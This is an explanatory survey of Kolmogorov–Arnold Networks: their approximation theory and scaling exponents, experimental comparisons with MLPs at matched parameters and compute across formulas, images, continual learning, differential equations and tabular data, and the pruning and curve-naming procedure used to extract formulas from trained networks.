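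Kůrková's construction can require a large network. She estimated that the two hidden layers need nm(m + 1) and m²(m + 1)ⁿ units, where n is the number of inputs and m depends on the accuracy required and on how fast f varies. For m = 10, the second layer has 12,100 units with two inputs and about 1.5 million with four. Kůrková acknowledged that universal approximation had already been proved for MLPs, but she defended her construction because it made such estimates possible. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem was relevant to neural networks, but its approximate form guaranteed little beyond what was already known for MLPs.

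### The approximation theorem in the KAN paper

Liu and colleagues accepted that the original theorem was of little practical use, so they allowed any number of layers and nodes and assumed that the one-variable functions are smooth. They argued that most functions in science are smooth and have a sparse layered structure, and that typical cases matter more than the worst ones.

Their own theorem applies to a target f that can be written exactly as a KAN of some shape, with edge functions that all have k + 1 continuous derivatives. It states that there are splines of order k and grid size G for which

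largest error ≤ C · G^−(k+1)

where C does not depend on G. With cubic splines (k = 3), doubling the grid cuts this bound 16-fold, and a grid ten times finer cuts it 10,000-fold. The bound for the slope of the function shrinks more slowly, eightfold for each doubling, which matters when the network has to solve a differential equation. The number of inputs does not appear in the exponent, and this is what the paper means by beating the curse of dimensionality.

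The proof is short. A standard result about splines gives the error for each edge function separately. Liu and colleagues then replace the true functions with splines one layer at a time and add up the errors, one per layer.

This proof does not use Kolmogorov's theorem, which gives a representation for every continuous function but does not guarantee that the representation is smooth. The new theorem guarantees that if a smooth KAN for the target exists, a spline KAN of the same shape can closely approximate it.

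### Does a smooth representation exist?

Many formulas have a smooth representation if the network has enough layers. Liu and colleagues give the example exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)), which fits a KAN of shape [4,2,1,1]. The first layer squares the inputs, the second applies the sines and the third applies the exponential. There may be no smooth version with only two layers. In an experiment on a similar function, the shape that Kolmogorov's theorem prescribes for four inputs, [4,9,1], did much worse than a three-layer KAN of shape [4,2,2,1].

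Some smooth functions have no exact representation as a KAN with smooth edge functions. An edge function with four derivatives has a Vitushkin ratio (derivatives divided by variables) of 4, so some functions of ten variables with fewer than 40 derivatives cannot be represented by any stack of such edge functions, however deep. Textbook formulas usually can be, because they consist of sums, products and familiar one-variable functions, and products reduce to sums and squares. Special functions of several variables are less certain, and Liu and colleagues wrote that it would be surprising if a Bessel function of two variables had an exact representation of this kind. They still found compact approximations to such functions, including a [2,2,1] KAN that fitted a Jacobian elliptic function with a test RMSE below 0.01. The theorem gives no guarantee for these approximations, and a finer grid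 can reduce the error only to the gap between the target and the nearest smooth KAN of that shape.

Liu and colleagues also conceded that no method can beat the curse of dimensionality on broad classes of smooth functions. Ni and colleagues have since proved how this limits KANs on the class of all functions of d inputs whose derivatives up to a given order stay below a fixed size. Suppose we place N^d points on a regular grid and choose whether to put a small smooth bump at each one. Every pattern of bumps is a function in the class, so a network that can approximate the whole class must be able to reproduce every pattern.

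The number of parameters limits how many points a network can handle in this way. For an MLP with suitable activations, the limit is proportional to the square of its parameter count. An MLP can reproduce a KAN using a number of parameters at most proportional to the square of the KAN's, so N^d is at most proportional to the fourth power of the KAN's parameter count. If the required accuracy corresponds to N = 3, the minimum number of KAN parameters grows in proportion to 3^(d/4), which is 243 for 20 inputs and about 3.5 billion for 80. The proof covers spline KANs of any depth but leaves out the SiLU part.

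Wang and colleagues had earlier shown that very deep KANs with P parameters can approximate functions of d inputs that have s derivatives with an error proportional to P^(−2s/d). The exponent is twice that of classical methods, but it still depends on d, and the construction needs parameters too precise to store in any fixed number of bits.

### What the constant hides

The constant C depends on the target and on the chosen representation, and therefore on the number of inputs. Liu and colleagues note this dependence but leave the details to future work. For example, suppose a network represents exp(sin(πx) + y²), and its splines for the sine and the square are each off by at most δ. The middle node, which adds them, may then be off by 2δ. The exponential multiplies this error by its slope, which reaches e² ≈ 7.4 when the sum is 2, so the output may be off by about 15δ, plus the error of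 the last spline. If another exponential followed, the combined slope would reach about 12,000. The power of G would still be −4, but the network would need a much finer grid to reach the same accuracy.

Accuracy also depends on the curves being fitted. Doubling the frequency of a sine wave makes its fourth derivative 16 times larger, which cancels the gain from doubling the grid resolution.

The paper's example with 100 inputs is exp((1/100) Σ sin²(πxᵢ/2)). Each of its 100 inner edge functions is scaled by 1/100, and so is the error of each spline. The errors therefore add up to no more than the error of one unscaled spline, and the exponential multiplies them by at most e, so the constant for this target is no worse than it would be with one input. Without the factor of 1/100, the errors could add up to a hundred times as much, and the slope of the exponential could reach e¹⁰⁰. An experiment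 on this function shows that a KAN can handle 100 inputs when the target keeps the constant small, but it doesn't show how common such targets are.

### Scaling exponents, and whether MLPs escape too

The theorem predicts how fast the error falls as a network grows. If the error is proportional to N^−α, where N is now the number of parameters, then α is the scaling exponent, and cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/α) times as many parameters. For a KAN of fixed shape, N grows in proportion to the grid size, so α = k + 1. Liu and colleagues compare this with three earlier theories. Sharma and Kaplan derived (k + 1)/d, where d is the number of dimensions the data actually occupy. Michaud and colleagues found (k + 1)/2 for targets computed by operations on one or two numbers at a time, such as squaring and multiplying. Poggio and colleagues found m/2 for functions with a sparse layered structure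 and m continuous derivatives.

| Theory | Largest building block of the target | Exponent α | Value for k = 3, m = 4, d = 100 | Growth in parameters for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | a function of all d variables | (k + 1)/d | 0.04 | 10²⁵ |
| Michaud and colleagues | an operation on two variables | (k + 1)/2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Poggio and colleagues | a function of two variables | m/2 | 2 | 3.2 |
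| Liu and colleagues | a function of one variable | k + 1 | 4 | 1.8 |

Each of the four exponents is a degree of smoothness divided by the number of variables in the largest building block, much like Vitushkin's ratio. The KAN exponent, which Liu and colleagues call the best of the four, is larger because the theorem assumes more about the target. A smooth function of two variables satisfies the assumption behind m/2 but may have no smooth KAN representation.

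Liu and colleagues claimed that KANs beat the curse of dimensionality because they make use of a target's low-dimensional structure, which MLPs do not. Ni and colleagues' core objection is that researchers had proved similar results for MLPs years before KANs existed. In work from 2016 and 2017, Hrushikesh Mhaskar, Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio, who had dismissed Kolmogorov's theorem in 1989, studied functions that combine their inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. With eight inputs, such a tree has seven two-variable functions. If each has n derivatives, a network wired like the tree reaches an error of ε with a number of units proportional to (d − 1) · ε^(−2/n), where d is the number of inputs. Going from eight inputs to 16 roughly doubles the network but leaves the exponent unchanged, so MLPs also escape the curse on layered targets.

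This result assumes an MLP wired to match the target, just as the KAN theorem assumes a KAN whose shape fits the target. A fully connected MLP contains the matching network, with the surplus weights set to zero, but training has to find it.

The gap between exponents of 4 and 2 also depends partly on how one counts parameters. Rewriting a KAN of fixed shape as an ordinary MLP leaves the error unchanged, but the MLP's full weight matrices grow as G², so the exponent per parameter drops to 2. Counting only the nonzero weights, in a layout that avoids repeats, brings it back to 4. Compositional structure therefore helps both kinds of network, and a KAN's advantage is that its layout stores one-variable functions compactly.

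### What training finds

The theorem guarantees only that good splines exist. In a grid extension experiment on exp(sin(πx) + y²), Liu and colleagues tested whether training finds them. The [2,1,1] network's test RMSE fell roughly as G⁻³ rather than G⁻⁴, so doubling the grid cut the error about eightfold instead of 16-fold. A few samples had much larger errors than the rest, which Liu and colleagues attributed to boundary effects, and an error based on the median sample fell at a rate closer to G⁻⁴. But the theorem bounds the error everywhere in the region, including at its edges, so splines that are accurate there exist. Training did not find them, and Liu and colleagues name optimization as the probable cause.

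The larger [2,5,1] network was limited by its 1,000 training samples, and its test error rose again past about G = 50. Between G = 50 and G = 1,000, the theorem's bound falls by a factor of 160,000, but the number of spline coefficients grows to about 15,000. That is 15 per training sample, too many for the data to determine. The bound applies to the best possible splines, so it is of little help at that point.

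In 2025, Wei Liu, Eleni Chatzi and Zhilu Lai extended the guarantee to networks fitted to a limited number of examples. They proved that as the number of examples grows, the error of a fitted spline KAN shrinks at a rate whose exponent does not depend on the number of inputs. Ni and colleagues note that this result also requires a target with a smooth KAN representation.

Ni and colleagues showed that MLPs can be hard to train because they must find which inputs each component of the target uses. They built a target from 64 sine waves, each depending on one of 64 inputs, and an MLP with 64 sine nodes that can compute it exactly. With the right weights set by hand, the network's mean squared error was about 2 × 10⁻¹³. When they trained it from random weights, the error stayed at 0.54, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1. When they gave it only the directions of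 the waves and trained the rest, the error fell to about 9 × 10⁻⁶.

To analyse spectral bias, Wang and colleagues compared how fast training corrects different kinds of error. For a single-layer KAN, the ratio of the fastest rate to the slowest is at most a constant times the number of inputs, however fine the grid. This bound excludes a few directions of parameter change, most of them harmless, such as moving a constant from one input's curve to another's. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the ratio grows with the fourth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies it by 16.

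In one of their experiments, the targets were random functions of two to four inputs with no built-in layered structure. MLPs reached a lower training error on the smoother functions, and KANs did on the rougher ones. KANs overfitted the most complicated targets, but training on ten times as many samples reduced the problem. The approximation theorem covers only smooth, layered targets, so it cannot explain KANs' advantage on the rougher functions. KANs' weaker spectral bias is a more likely explanation.

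Other work studies whether training converges. *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a KAN with one hidden layer that sorts examples into two classes. The analysis assumes that a simplified version of the network, linearised around its random starting point, can separate the classes by a margin γ. The training loss after T steps is then at most of order 1/(γ²T) for a fixed step size, and the expected loss on new examples is of order 1/(γ⁴n) for n training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. An earlier proof for regression had a faster rate but required the network's width to grow as a power of the problem's size, while here the width only has to grow as a power of the logarithm of that size.

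Halving the margin γ makes the bound on new examples 16 times larger. The network also differs from the original KAN in that it passes each middle node's sum through a bounded curve such as tanh to keep it within the range of the next splines. More importantly, the proof works by showing that the coefficients stay within a limited distance of their random starting values. It establishes that such a network can learn to classify, but not that training will turn a random curve into the sine or square that the approximation theorem assumes.

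## Comparisons at equal parameters and equal compute

Theory does not settle whether a trained KAN is more accurate than a trained MLP, so researchers have compared the two experimentally. Such a comparison is fair only if both networks get the same budget, which can be measured in parameters, arithmetic operations, training time or tuning effort. Two networks that match on one of these measures can differ a hundredfold on another.

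### What "equal size" can mean

In *KAN or MLP*, released in July 2024, Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang of the National University of Singapore gave formulas for two of these budgets. A KAN layer with d_in inputs, d_out outputs, grid size G and order K has

d_in × d_out × (G + K + 3) + d_out

parameters, against d_in × d_out + d_out for an MLP layer. Each KAN connection has G + K spline coefficients and three other numbers, which include the scales of the spline and SiLU parts. The KAN layer's FLOPs come to

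d_in × d_out × [9K(G + 1.5K) + 2G − 2.5K + 3]

and the MLP layer's to 2 × d_in × d_out. Both need a few more operations for the fixed activation function, which the figures below leave out. The largest term, 9K(G + 1.5K), is the cost of the recursive B-spline formula.

A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs has 4,096 connections. With five grid intervals and cubic pieces, the KAN layer has 4,096 × 11 + 64 = 45,120 parameters, about 11 times the MLP layer's 4,160. The bracketed term in the FLOPs formula is 256.5 + 10 − 7.5 + 3 = 262, so the KAN layer needs about 1.07 million operations, about 130 times the MLP layer's roughly 8,200. A KAN therefore has to be much smaller to match an MLP's FLOPs than to match its parameters.

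The FLOP formula assumes the computer evaluates all G + K bumps of every spline, as a GPU does. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Khalid, Freire and colleagues, 2026) points out that only K + 1 bumps are nonzero for any given input, four in the cubic case. A chip designed for KANs can look up those four values in a stored table and multiply them by their coefficients, so a finer grid adds no multiplications. By the paper's count, a cubic KAN then needs about six times as many multiplications as an MLP of the same shape.

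Suppose an MLP has three inputs, two hidden layers of 64 nodes and two outputs. The table gives the hidden-layer width at which a cubic KAN with five grid intervals uses the same resources as this MLP. The first two rows follow from the formulas in *KAN or MLP*, and the third from Khalid and colleagues.

| What the two networks share | Cost of a KAN connection relative to an MLP connection | Width of the matching KAN |
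|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 11 | about 18 |
| FLOPs on a GPU | 131 | about 4 |
| Multiplications on a dedicated chip | 6 | about 25 |

The last row is a best case for the KAN. Khalid and colleagues count neither table look-ups nor the fetching of coefficients from memory, and a KAN has more coefficients to fetch. They have not checked their estimates against a physical chip.

Researchers also disagree about how to count parameters. Cacciatore, Morelli and colleagues (2024), in *A Preliminary Study on Continual Learning in Computer Vision Using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, found G + K + 6 parameters per connection in the original KAN software. Four of these are used only for replacing a curve with a named function and do nothing in ordinary training. EfficientKAN, a faster rewrite, has G + K + 2 per connection. The 64-by-64 layer therefore has 57,408 parameters in the original software and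 40,960 in EfficientKAN.

Training time depends heavily on the software. *A comprehensive and FAIR comparison between MLP and KAN representations* (Shukla, Toscano and colleagues, 2024) fitted one function with a B-spline KAN of 4,317 parameters and an MLP of 3,401. A training step took 182 milliseconds for the KAN and 1.3 for the MLP. Although the KAN ran for a quarter as many steps, it took about 76 minutes to train, compared with about two for the MLP. Cacciatore and colleagues compared networks that all had about 914,000 parameters. The original KAN software took about 16 seconds per pass through the data, while EfficientKAN and the MLP each took one or two.

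Tuning is harder to equalise. Besides a width, a depth and a learning rate (the size of each training step), a KAN needs a grid size, a spline order and a grid range, and settings from one problem may fail on another. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 on a one-dimensional test. When Cacciatore and colleagues trained the same software on images, the best rate they found was 0.0001.

### Twenty-eight datasets at matched budgets

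Yu, Yu and Wang compared KANs and MLPs on eight tabular, eight image, two audio and two text datasets, and on eight formulas from the original KAN paper. Outside the formula tasks, both kinds of network had one or two hidden layers. The MLPs were 32 to 1,024 nodes wide, and the KANs were 2 to 16 nodes wide with three to 20 grid intervals. Each network trained for 20 passes through the data, or 40 on one audio dataset. The researchers recorded each network's best test score and compared the best KAN with the best MLP at each parameter or compute budget.

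MLPs were more accurate than KANs on six of the eight tabular datasets, KANs were more accurate on one, and the two were almost equal on the other. On images, MLPs were more accurate in all eight comparisons at equal parameters and at equal FLOPs. They were also more accurate on both audio datasets and on a text dataset of news articles. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical, KANs were slightly more accurate at equal parameters and MLPs were slightly more accurate at equal FLOPs.

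By contrast, KANs had lower error than MLPs on seven of the eight formulas at equal parameters. At equal FLOPs this advantage mostly disappeared. KANs were ahead on two formulas and MLPs on one, with little difference on the other five. Liu and colleagues had based their accuracy claim mainly on this kind of task, so the study supports the claim at equal parameters but gives little reason to expect the same on other kinds of task.

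The main weakness of the comparison is that the KANs were narrow. MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, and the first layer of every KAN reduced them to 16 numbers or fewer. The largest KAN in the search had about 363,000 parameters for these images, most of them in fine grids. With the coarsest grid and lowest spline order in the search, the same number of parameters would have allowed a hidden layer of about 57 nodes, which the researchers did not try. They went up to 32 nodes when they repeated four of the comparisons with LBFGS, a training method that uses estimates of how the error surface curves. MLPs kept their lead on two image datasets and one tabular dataset, and KANs kept theirs on another tabular dataset.

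Recording the best test score is also a flaw, since it uses the test data to decide when to stop and which network to report. This usually helps whichever side has more attempts. On images, the search covered 48 combinations of width, grid size and order for KANs at each depth, and 12 combinations of width and activation function for MLPs. On tables, KANs had three times as many combinations as on images because the search also varied the range of the splines. The bias therefore favoured KANs and can't explain why they lost. On the formulas, where KANs had twice as many attempts as MLPs, it may have helped them win.

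On every task except images and formulas, the MLPs had normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network to keep training stable. The KANs had none, and Yu, Yu and Wang tried wider spline ranges to compensate. MLPs won every time on images, where neither network had normalisation.

There is little other work on images, but it mostly agrees. *Understanding the Limitations of B-Spline KANs*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper on vision and scientific problems, reports that KANs matched or beat MLPs with fewer parameters on small problems, but needed more compute and performed worse at larger scales. Cacciatore and colleagues suggest this is because a spline responds to one pixel at a time, whereas recognising an object depends on how pixels combine.

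KANs can still replace MLPs in parts of larger systems. *KAN-Dreamer* (Shi and Luan, 2025) modifies DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. It replaces the MLPs that predict the reward and whether an episode will continue with FastKAN, the Gaussian variant. On a simulated walking task, the modified agent learned as well and as quickly as the MLP version.

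### Splines inside an MLP

To find out why KANs did well on formulas, Yu, Yu and Wang changed one part of the network at a time in an ablation study. They kept the MLP's weight matrices but replaced its fixed activation functions with learnable B-splines, and narrowed its hidden layers to 10 or 20 nodes to offset the added parameters and computation. On all eight formulas, these MLPs matched or beat the KANs.

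Adding splines to MLPs barely helped on two image datasets, but it raised them to about the level of the KANs on the two tabular datasets where KANs had done best. It made little difference whether the spline came before or after the weights, or whether every connection had its own spline.

The last result matters most for the design of KANs. Giving each node of the 64-by-64 MLP layer one spline with eight coefficients adds 512 parameters to the layer's 4,160 and, by the same formulas, about 16,500 FLOPs to its 8,200. A KAN layer of the same size needs 45,120 parameters and 1.07 million FLOPs because it has a separate curve on each of its 4,096 connections. If one curve per node is enough, most of those parameters and FLOPs do not improve accuracy. This fits the argument that a KAN is an MLP in another notation.

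On most of these formula tasks, KANs had lower errors than ReLU networks with the same number of parameters. In the ablation, this advantage came from the splines, which Liu and colleagues brought into the debate as part of the KAN. The ablation measured only accuracy, though. A network with one function per node lacks the separate function for each connection that some readers want to see.

KANs have also done well against stronger baselines. *Singularity Formation* (2026) compares a KAN with several, including an MLP that first converts its inputs into random waves. Each baseline comes in two sizes, one as wide as the KAN and one about 3.2 times wider, which gives it roughly as many parameters as a KAN with ten grid intervals. The KAN had the highest peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of accuracy. Using a finer grid in only the first layer improved it considerably and added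 little training time. By the FLOP formula, though, a baseline would have to be about 14 times wider than a cubic KAN with ten grid intervals to use as much arithmetic.

### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose what they have learned when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Liu and colleagues claimed that KANs suffer less from it. They trained a KAN on a curve with five peaks, one peak at a time, and it kept the earlier peaks as it learned the later ones. Each peak was in a different part of the input range, so new data did not change the spline coefficients for the earlier peaks.

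Yu, Yu and Wang tried a harder version with the MNIST digits. The networks learned to recognise 0, 1 and 2, then 3, 4 and 5, then 6 to 9, with one pass through each group. At about 0.4 million parameters, the KAN ended with an average accuracy of 31.7% over the three groups and the MLP with 75.6%. The KAN scored 0% on the first two groups and 95.1% on the last, while the MLP scored 74.5%, 64.6% and 87.7%. KANs did no better at any other parameter budget or at equal FLOPs.

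The KAN did not forget earlier peaks in the five-peak test because each peak occupied its own part of the input range. With images of digits, a given pixel can be dark or light whichever digit is shown, so training on new digits changes the same parts of the splines that earlier digits used.

Cacciatore and colleagues reached a partly different result. They split the digits into five pairs and gave every network about 914,000 parameters, with a KAN of shape [784,128,10] and an MLP with three hidden layers. They tried 200 combinations of learning rate, rate decay and number of passes for each network. A network that forgot nothing would have approached 100% accuracy over all ten digits. The best EfficientKAN reached 52%, the best MLP 40% and the best KAN in the original software 28%.

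The studies agree that the original kind of KAN does worse than an MLP but disagree about whether a better-trained KAN also would. The learning rate probably accounts for much of the difference between their results. The best EfficientKAN used a rate of 0.00001 and reduced it before each new pair of digits, whereas Yu, Yu and Wang used the training settings from their vision experiments, with rates of 0.001 or 0.0001. A lower rate helps a network keep what it has learned but slows new learning. By the fifth pair, EfficientKAN's rate was so low that it learned almost nothing about 8 and 9. Its 52% was also the best of 200 results on the test data. The experiment shows that a KAN can forget more slowly than an MLP of the same size, but both networks forgot a great deal, whereas memory was nearly perfect in the five-peak test.

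### Differential equations and physical systems

Scientists also use neural networks to solve differential equations. A physics-informed network takes a position and a time and outputs the solution there, and training penalises violations of the equation or its boundary conditions. Shukla and colleagues compared KANs and MLPs on six such benchmarks. They gave both the same aids, including a scheme that gives more weight to points where the error is large.

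The first test was plain function fitting, on a curve with a sudden jump and a mix of slow and fast waves. The KAN with 4,317 parameters had an error of 0.32%, and a KAN with 37,041 parameters did hardly any better at 0.29%. The MLP, with 3,401 parameters, had an error of 0.81%. At similar parameter counts, the B-spline KAN was clearly more accurate and much slower, which agrees with the formula results in *KAN or MLP*.

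The ranking was different for differential equations, where Shukla and colleagues concluded that the original B-spline KANs lacked accuracy and efficiency. One possible reason is that splines approximate a function's slope less accurately than its values. KANs that used low-order orthogonal polynomials instead of splines performed about as well as MLPs, but some runs diverged when the researchers changed the random starting point or raised the polynomial order.

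KANs built from Chebyshev polynomials, which oscillate across the whole interval from −1 to 1, can be unstable to train. In Shukla and colleagues' function-fitting test, a Chebyshev KAN broke down after 2,000 training steps and had an error of 7.43%. When they passed the values between layers through tanh to keep them between −1 and 1, training became stable and the error fell to 0.79%, almost the same as the MLP's.

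In *DeepOKAN*, Abueidda and two co-authors had reported that a KAN using Gaussian bumps was clearly more accurate than a standard MLP on three mechanics problems. Both were operator networks, which learn to map one function to another, such as the load on a plate to its deformation. Shukla and colleagues objected that this work and the original KAN paper had tested only shallow networks on simplified problems.

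The advantage of KANs over MLPs seems to depend on depth. Pant, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MLPs and KANs for data-driven learning in physical problems*, tested both in operator networks and in simulators that track how particles such as grains of soil move. KANs were much more accurate when the networks were shallow but had no consistent advantage when they were deep. Learned curves help most in shallow networks because an MLP with one hidden layer can only add up copies of a single fixed curve, whereas a deep MLP can build complicated shapes layer by layer. The findings of *DeepOKAN* and of Shukla and colleagues could therefore both be correct for the networks each study tested.

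The choice of basis for the learned curves also matters. Noorizadegan and colleagues note that studies designed to be fair often contradict one another. They cite Farea and Celebi, who found that the best basis, whether B-splines, Gaussians or waves, depends on the equation. A single verdict on "KANs" therefore covers networks that behave quite differently. The *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications*, from September 2026, still present modern MLPs as often more robust and efficient for differential equations, and describe KANs as sensitive to grid size and spline order.

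The result of a comparison can depend on how many parameters each network has. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (June 2026), Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues trained networks to predict the air pressure at 597 points around an aircraft wing section from the speed, the angle of the wing and the position of the point. They used 39 of their 98 simulations for training. Their MLP, with settings from earlier work on the same data, had 725,249 parameters and a test RMSE of 0.0311. Their best KAN, which used Chebyshev polynomials, had 6,875 parameters and an RMSE of 0.0346.

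The KAN's RMSE was about 11% higher than the MLP's, with about one hundredth of the parameters. Its average absolute error was 61% higher, 0.0137 against 0.0085, so the gap at a typical point was wider than the RMSE suggests. The KAN also blurred the shock waves that form at high speed. When Jaraiz and colleagues cut the MLP down to a similar number of parameters, it usually did slightly worse than the KAN, although the best small MLPs came close. They varied only the depth and width of these MLPs, whereas they had searched thousands of settings for the KAN. Their evidence favours a KAN when the model must be very small, but it might favour it less if they had searched as thoroughly for the best small MLP.

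Only 312 of the 2,472 randomly chosen KAN settings in the search led to successful training, mostly because the training steps grew uncontrollably large in the others. Even with the best settings, some random starting points gave poor KANs, while the MLP was fairly insensitive to them. The successful KAN learned quickly, levelling off after about 50 passes through the data, while the MLP needed about 500. If that pattern holds on other data, the 20 passes in *KAN or MLP* are unlikely to have handicapped the KANs more than the MLPs.

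### Tables of data

Results conflict most on tabular data, such as medical records or census data. *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (Poeta, Giobergia and colleagues, 2024) found KANs more accurate than MLPs on eight of nine datasets. Weeks later, Yu, Yu and Wang found MLPs ahead on six of eight. Poeta and colleagues used EfficientKAN with one hidden layer of 1 to 10 nodes and MLPs with one hidden layer of 10 to 100 nodes, so that the two had similar numbers of parameters. The KANs took about twice as long to train and in most cases used more FLOPs.

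Most of the KANs' eight leads were small. Five were 0.21 percentage points or less, and three of those were smaller than the spread between repeated runs of at least one of the networks. The exception was a set of about a million poker hands, where the network has to name the type of hand from five cards. The KAN scored 99.9% and the MLP 92.4%, even after the researchers made both networks ten times wider because the MLP was doing badly. The headline figures also compare the best KAN with the best MLP, which may differ in size.

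With very little data, the ranking reversed. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2024), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Low-Data Regimes*, used MLPs in which each node had its own SiLU with one adjustable parameter, far fewer than a spline needs. One task was to identify which of three 3D printers had made a part, using a dataset of 104 examples. Over 25 random splits of the data, the median accuracy was 0.91 for the MLPs and 0.53 for the KANs, where guessing would give about 0.33. Although the networks were only two nodes wide, the KANs had more parameters than there were training examples, and roughly ten times as many as the MLPs, which had 27 to 43.

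The gap was narrower on a breast cancer dataset of 569 patients. With three hidden layers, the MLPs had a median accuracy of 0.976 and the KANs 0.947. KANs did better with simpler splines. With two hidden layers, they reached 0.959 with quadratic splines but only 0.929 with fifth-order ones. Poeta and colleagues, using different software and settings, also found the MLP more accurate on this dataset, by 96.8% to 94.6%. It was the only one of their nine datasets on which the MLP won.

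In July 2026, *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues) compared the networks on 12 datasets. KANs were more accurate on nine, including all six two-class and multiclass datasets. Their lead averaged 2.9 percentage points on the two-class tasks and was typically 3.9 on the multiclass tasks. Differences were not statistically significant on tasks with ordered categories or several labels per example.

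Toledo and colleagues gave their KANs and MLPs the same shape, two hidden layers of 16 nodes, which left the KANs with about 16 times as many parameters on most of the datasets. An MLP of that shape can have as few as 403 parameters. Theirs also used dropout, randomly switching off a fifth of the nodes during training. Dropout is usually meant to stop large networks from overfitting, and in a layer of 16 nodes it probably reduced accuracy. The KANs had no dropout, and nobody tuned either network. On a mushroom dataset with 61,069 examples, the KAN took 629 seconds to train and the MLP took two. Toledo and colleagues recommend KANs where accuracy is critical, as in medical diagnosis, but a larger MLP without dropout might have matched the KANs' accuracy and still trained faster.

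| Study | KAN's parameters relative to the MLP's | The MLPs | More accurate on most datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KAN or MLP* | equal | up to 1,024 nodes wide, with normalisation | MLP, 6 of 8 |
| Poeta and colleagues | similar range of sizes | one hidden layer, up to 100 nodes on most sets | KAN, 8 of 9 |
| Pourkamali-Anaraki | about 10 times | two nodes wide, adjustable SiLU | MLP, 2 of 2 real datasets |
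| Toledo and colleagues | 4 to 17 times | two layers of 16 nodes on most sets, with dropout | KAN, 9 of 12 |

The strength of the MLP explains part of the conflict. KANs did best against plain, small or untuned MLPs, and worst against MLPs with normalisation and a choice of depths and activation functions. The amount of data explains another part. MLPs won on three of Toledo and colleagues' 12 datasets, which had 625, 645 and 1,702 examples. All three were among the five smallest, although KANs won on the other two. Having more parameters than the data can determine would hurt a KAN most on small datasets like these.

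The two 2024 studies with matched parameters also conflict less than their totals suggest. They seem to share two datasets, one on dry beans and one on US census income. The KAN was ahead on income in both studies, by 0.21 percentage points in Poeta and colleagues' tests. On beans, Yu, Yu and Wang found the MLP ahead, while Poeta and colleagues found the KAN ahead by 0.05 points.

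## Reading a formula off a trained network

KANs did best against MLPs on data generated from a formula, and the case that they are readable starts with the same kind of data. A freshly trained KAN is rarely readable, so Liu and colleagues developed a procedure that shrinks the network and then matches the remaining curves to known functions. They tested it on formulas they had chosen themselves, then on knots and a problem from quantum physics.

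### Shrinking the network

For exp(sin(πx) + y²), a user might begin with five middle nodes where one is enough, and training then has to switch off the other four. Engineers do this in MLPs with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss. A KAN connection has no single weight, so Liu and colleagues use the average absolute output of the edge function over the N training examples:

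|φ|₁ = (|φ(x₁)| + … + |φ(x_N)|) / N

An edge function that outputs 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.7 for four examples has a magnitude of 0.4. The magnitude of a layer, |Φ|₁, is the sum of the magnitudes of its edge functions.

On its own, this L1 penalty left many duplicate curves because it can be the same with duplicates as without them. In the exact [2,1,1] network for exp(sin(πx) + y²), with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the sine has an average magnitude of 0.64, the square 0.33 and the exponential 1.85. Suppose the network instead has two middle nodes, each receiving half the sine and half the square. Each node then holds half the original sum, so applying ½exp(2u) to each and adding the results gives the original output. The total magnitude of each layer, and therefore the L1 penalty, stays the same.

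Liu and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, the entropy of each layer, which measures how evenly the magnitude is spread over the edge functions:

S(Φ) = −Σ p ln p, where p = |φ|₁ / |Φ|₁

Here p is the share of one edge function, and the sum runs over the whole layer. The entropy is 0 if a single edge function has all the magnitude, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 if four have equal shares. In the example, doubling the middle node raises it by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in each layer, from 0.64 to 1.34 in the first and from 0 to 0.69 in the second. Training then minimises

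total loss = prediction error + s × (sum of layer magnitudes + sum of layer entropies)

where s sets the strength of the penalties. The software can weight the two sums differently, but usually counts them equally.

After training, the software prunes the network. For each middle node, it finds the largest magnitude among the incoming edge functions and the largest among the outgoing ones, and keeps the node only if both are above 0.01. Pruning removes whole nodes, so weak connections to the surviving nodes stay in the network but look faint in the drawing.

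Magnitude is an imperfect guide to importance. An edge function that is flat at 0.5 has a magnitude of 0.5 but passes on nothing about its input. An important edge can also have a small magnitude. Shrinking the sine and the square a hundredfold and stretching the exponential to compensate leaves the network's function unchanged, but it lowers the incoming magnitudes to 0.0064 and 0.0033, so pruning would delete the only node that matters. Training won't necessarily lead to this, though the L1 penalty does reward smaller inner curves. Later work has tried other ways to make a KAN sparser. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), for example, adds gates to the network and learns which parts to keep while it learns the curves.

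The result also depends on the settings. When Liu and colleagues trained the [2,5,1] network with no penalty, all five nodes stayed active and several looked much alike. With a penalty strength of 0.001, two nodes remained, near mirror images of each other, and at 0.1 only one remained. A grid that was too coarse led training to combine several curves to represent a single function, and some random starting values could leave a larger network than the function needed. With too few layers, some of the learned curves oscillated wildly. With too many, some connections turned into straight lines that pass the value along, and the standard SiLU part could produce a tangled network even under the penalties. Someone who doesn't already know the formula has to choose among these networks by their test error and how simple they look.

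### Naming the curves

Because training may have shifted or rescaled a curve, the software records the values that enter and leave an edge function and fits

y ≈ c · f(ax + b) + d

for a candidate f such as sine or square. It searches a grid of values for a and b, and finds c and d by ordinary linear regression. An edge function that has learned sin(πx) + 2 gives a = π, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 2. Users can choose f themselves, ask for suggestions, or let the software put its top suggestion on every connection.

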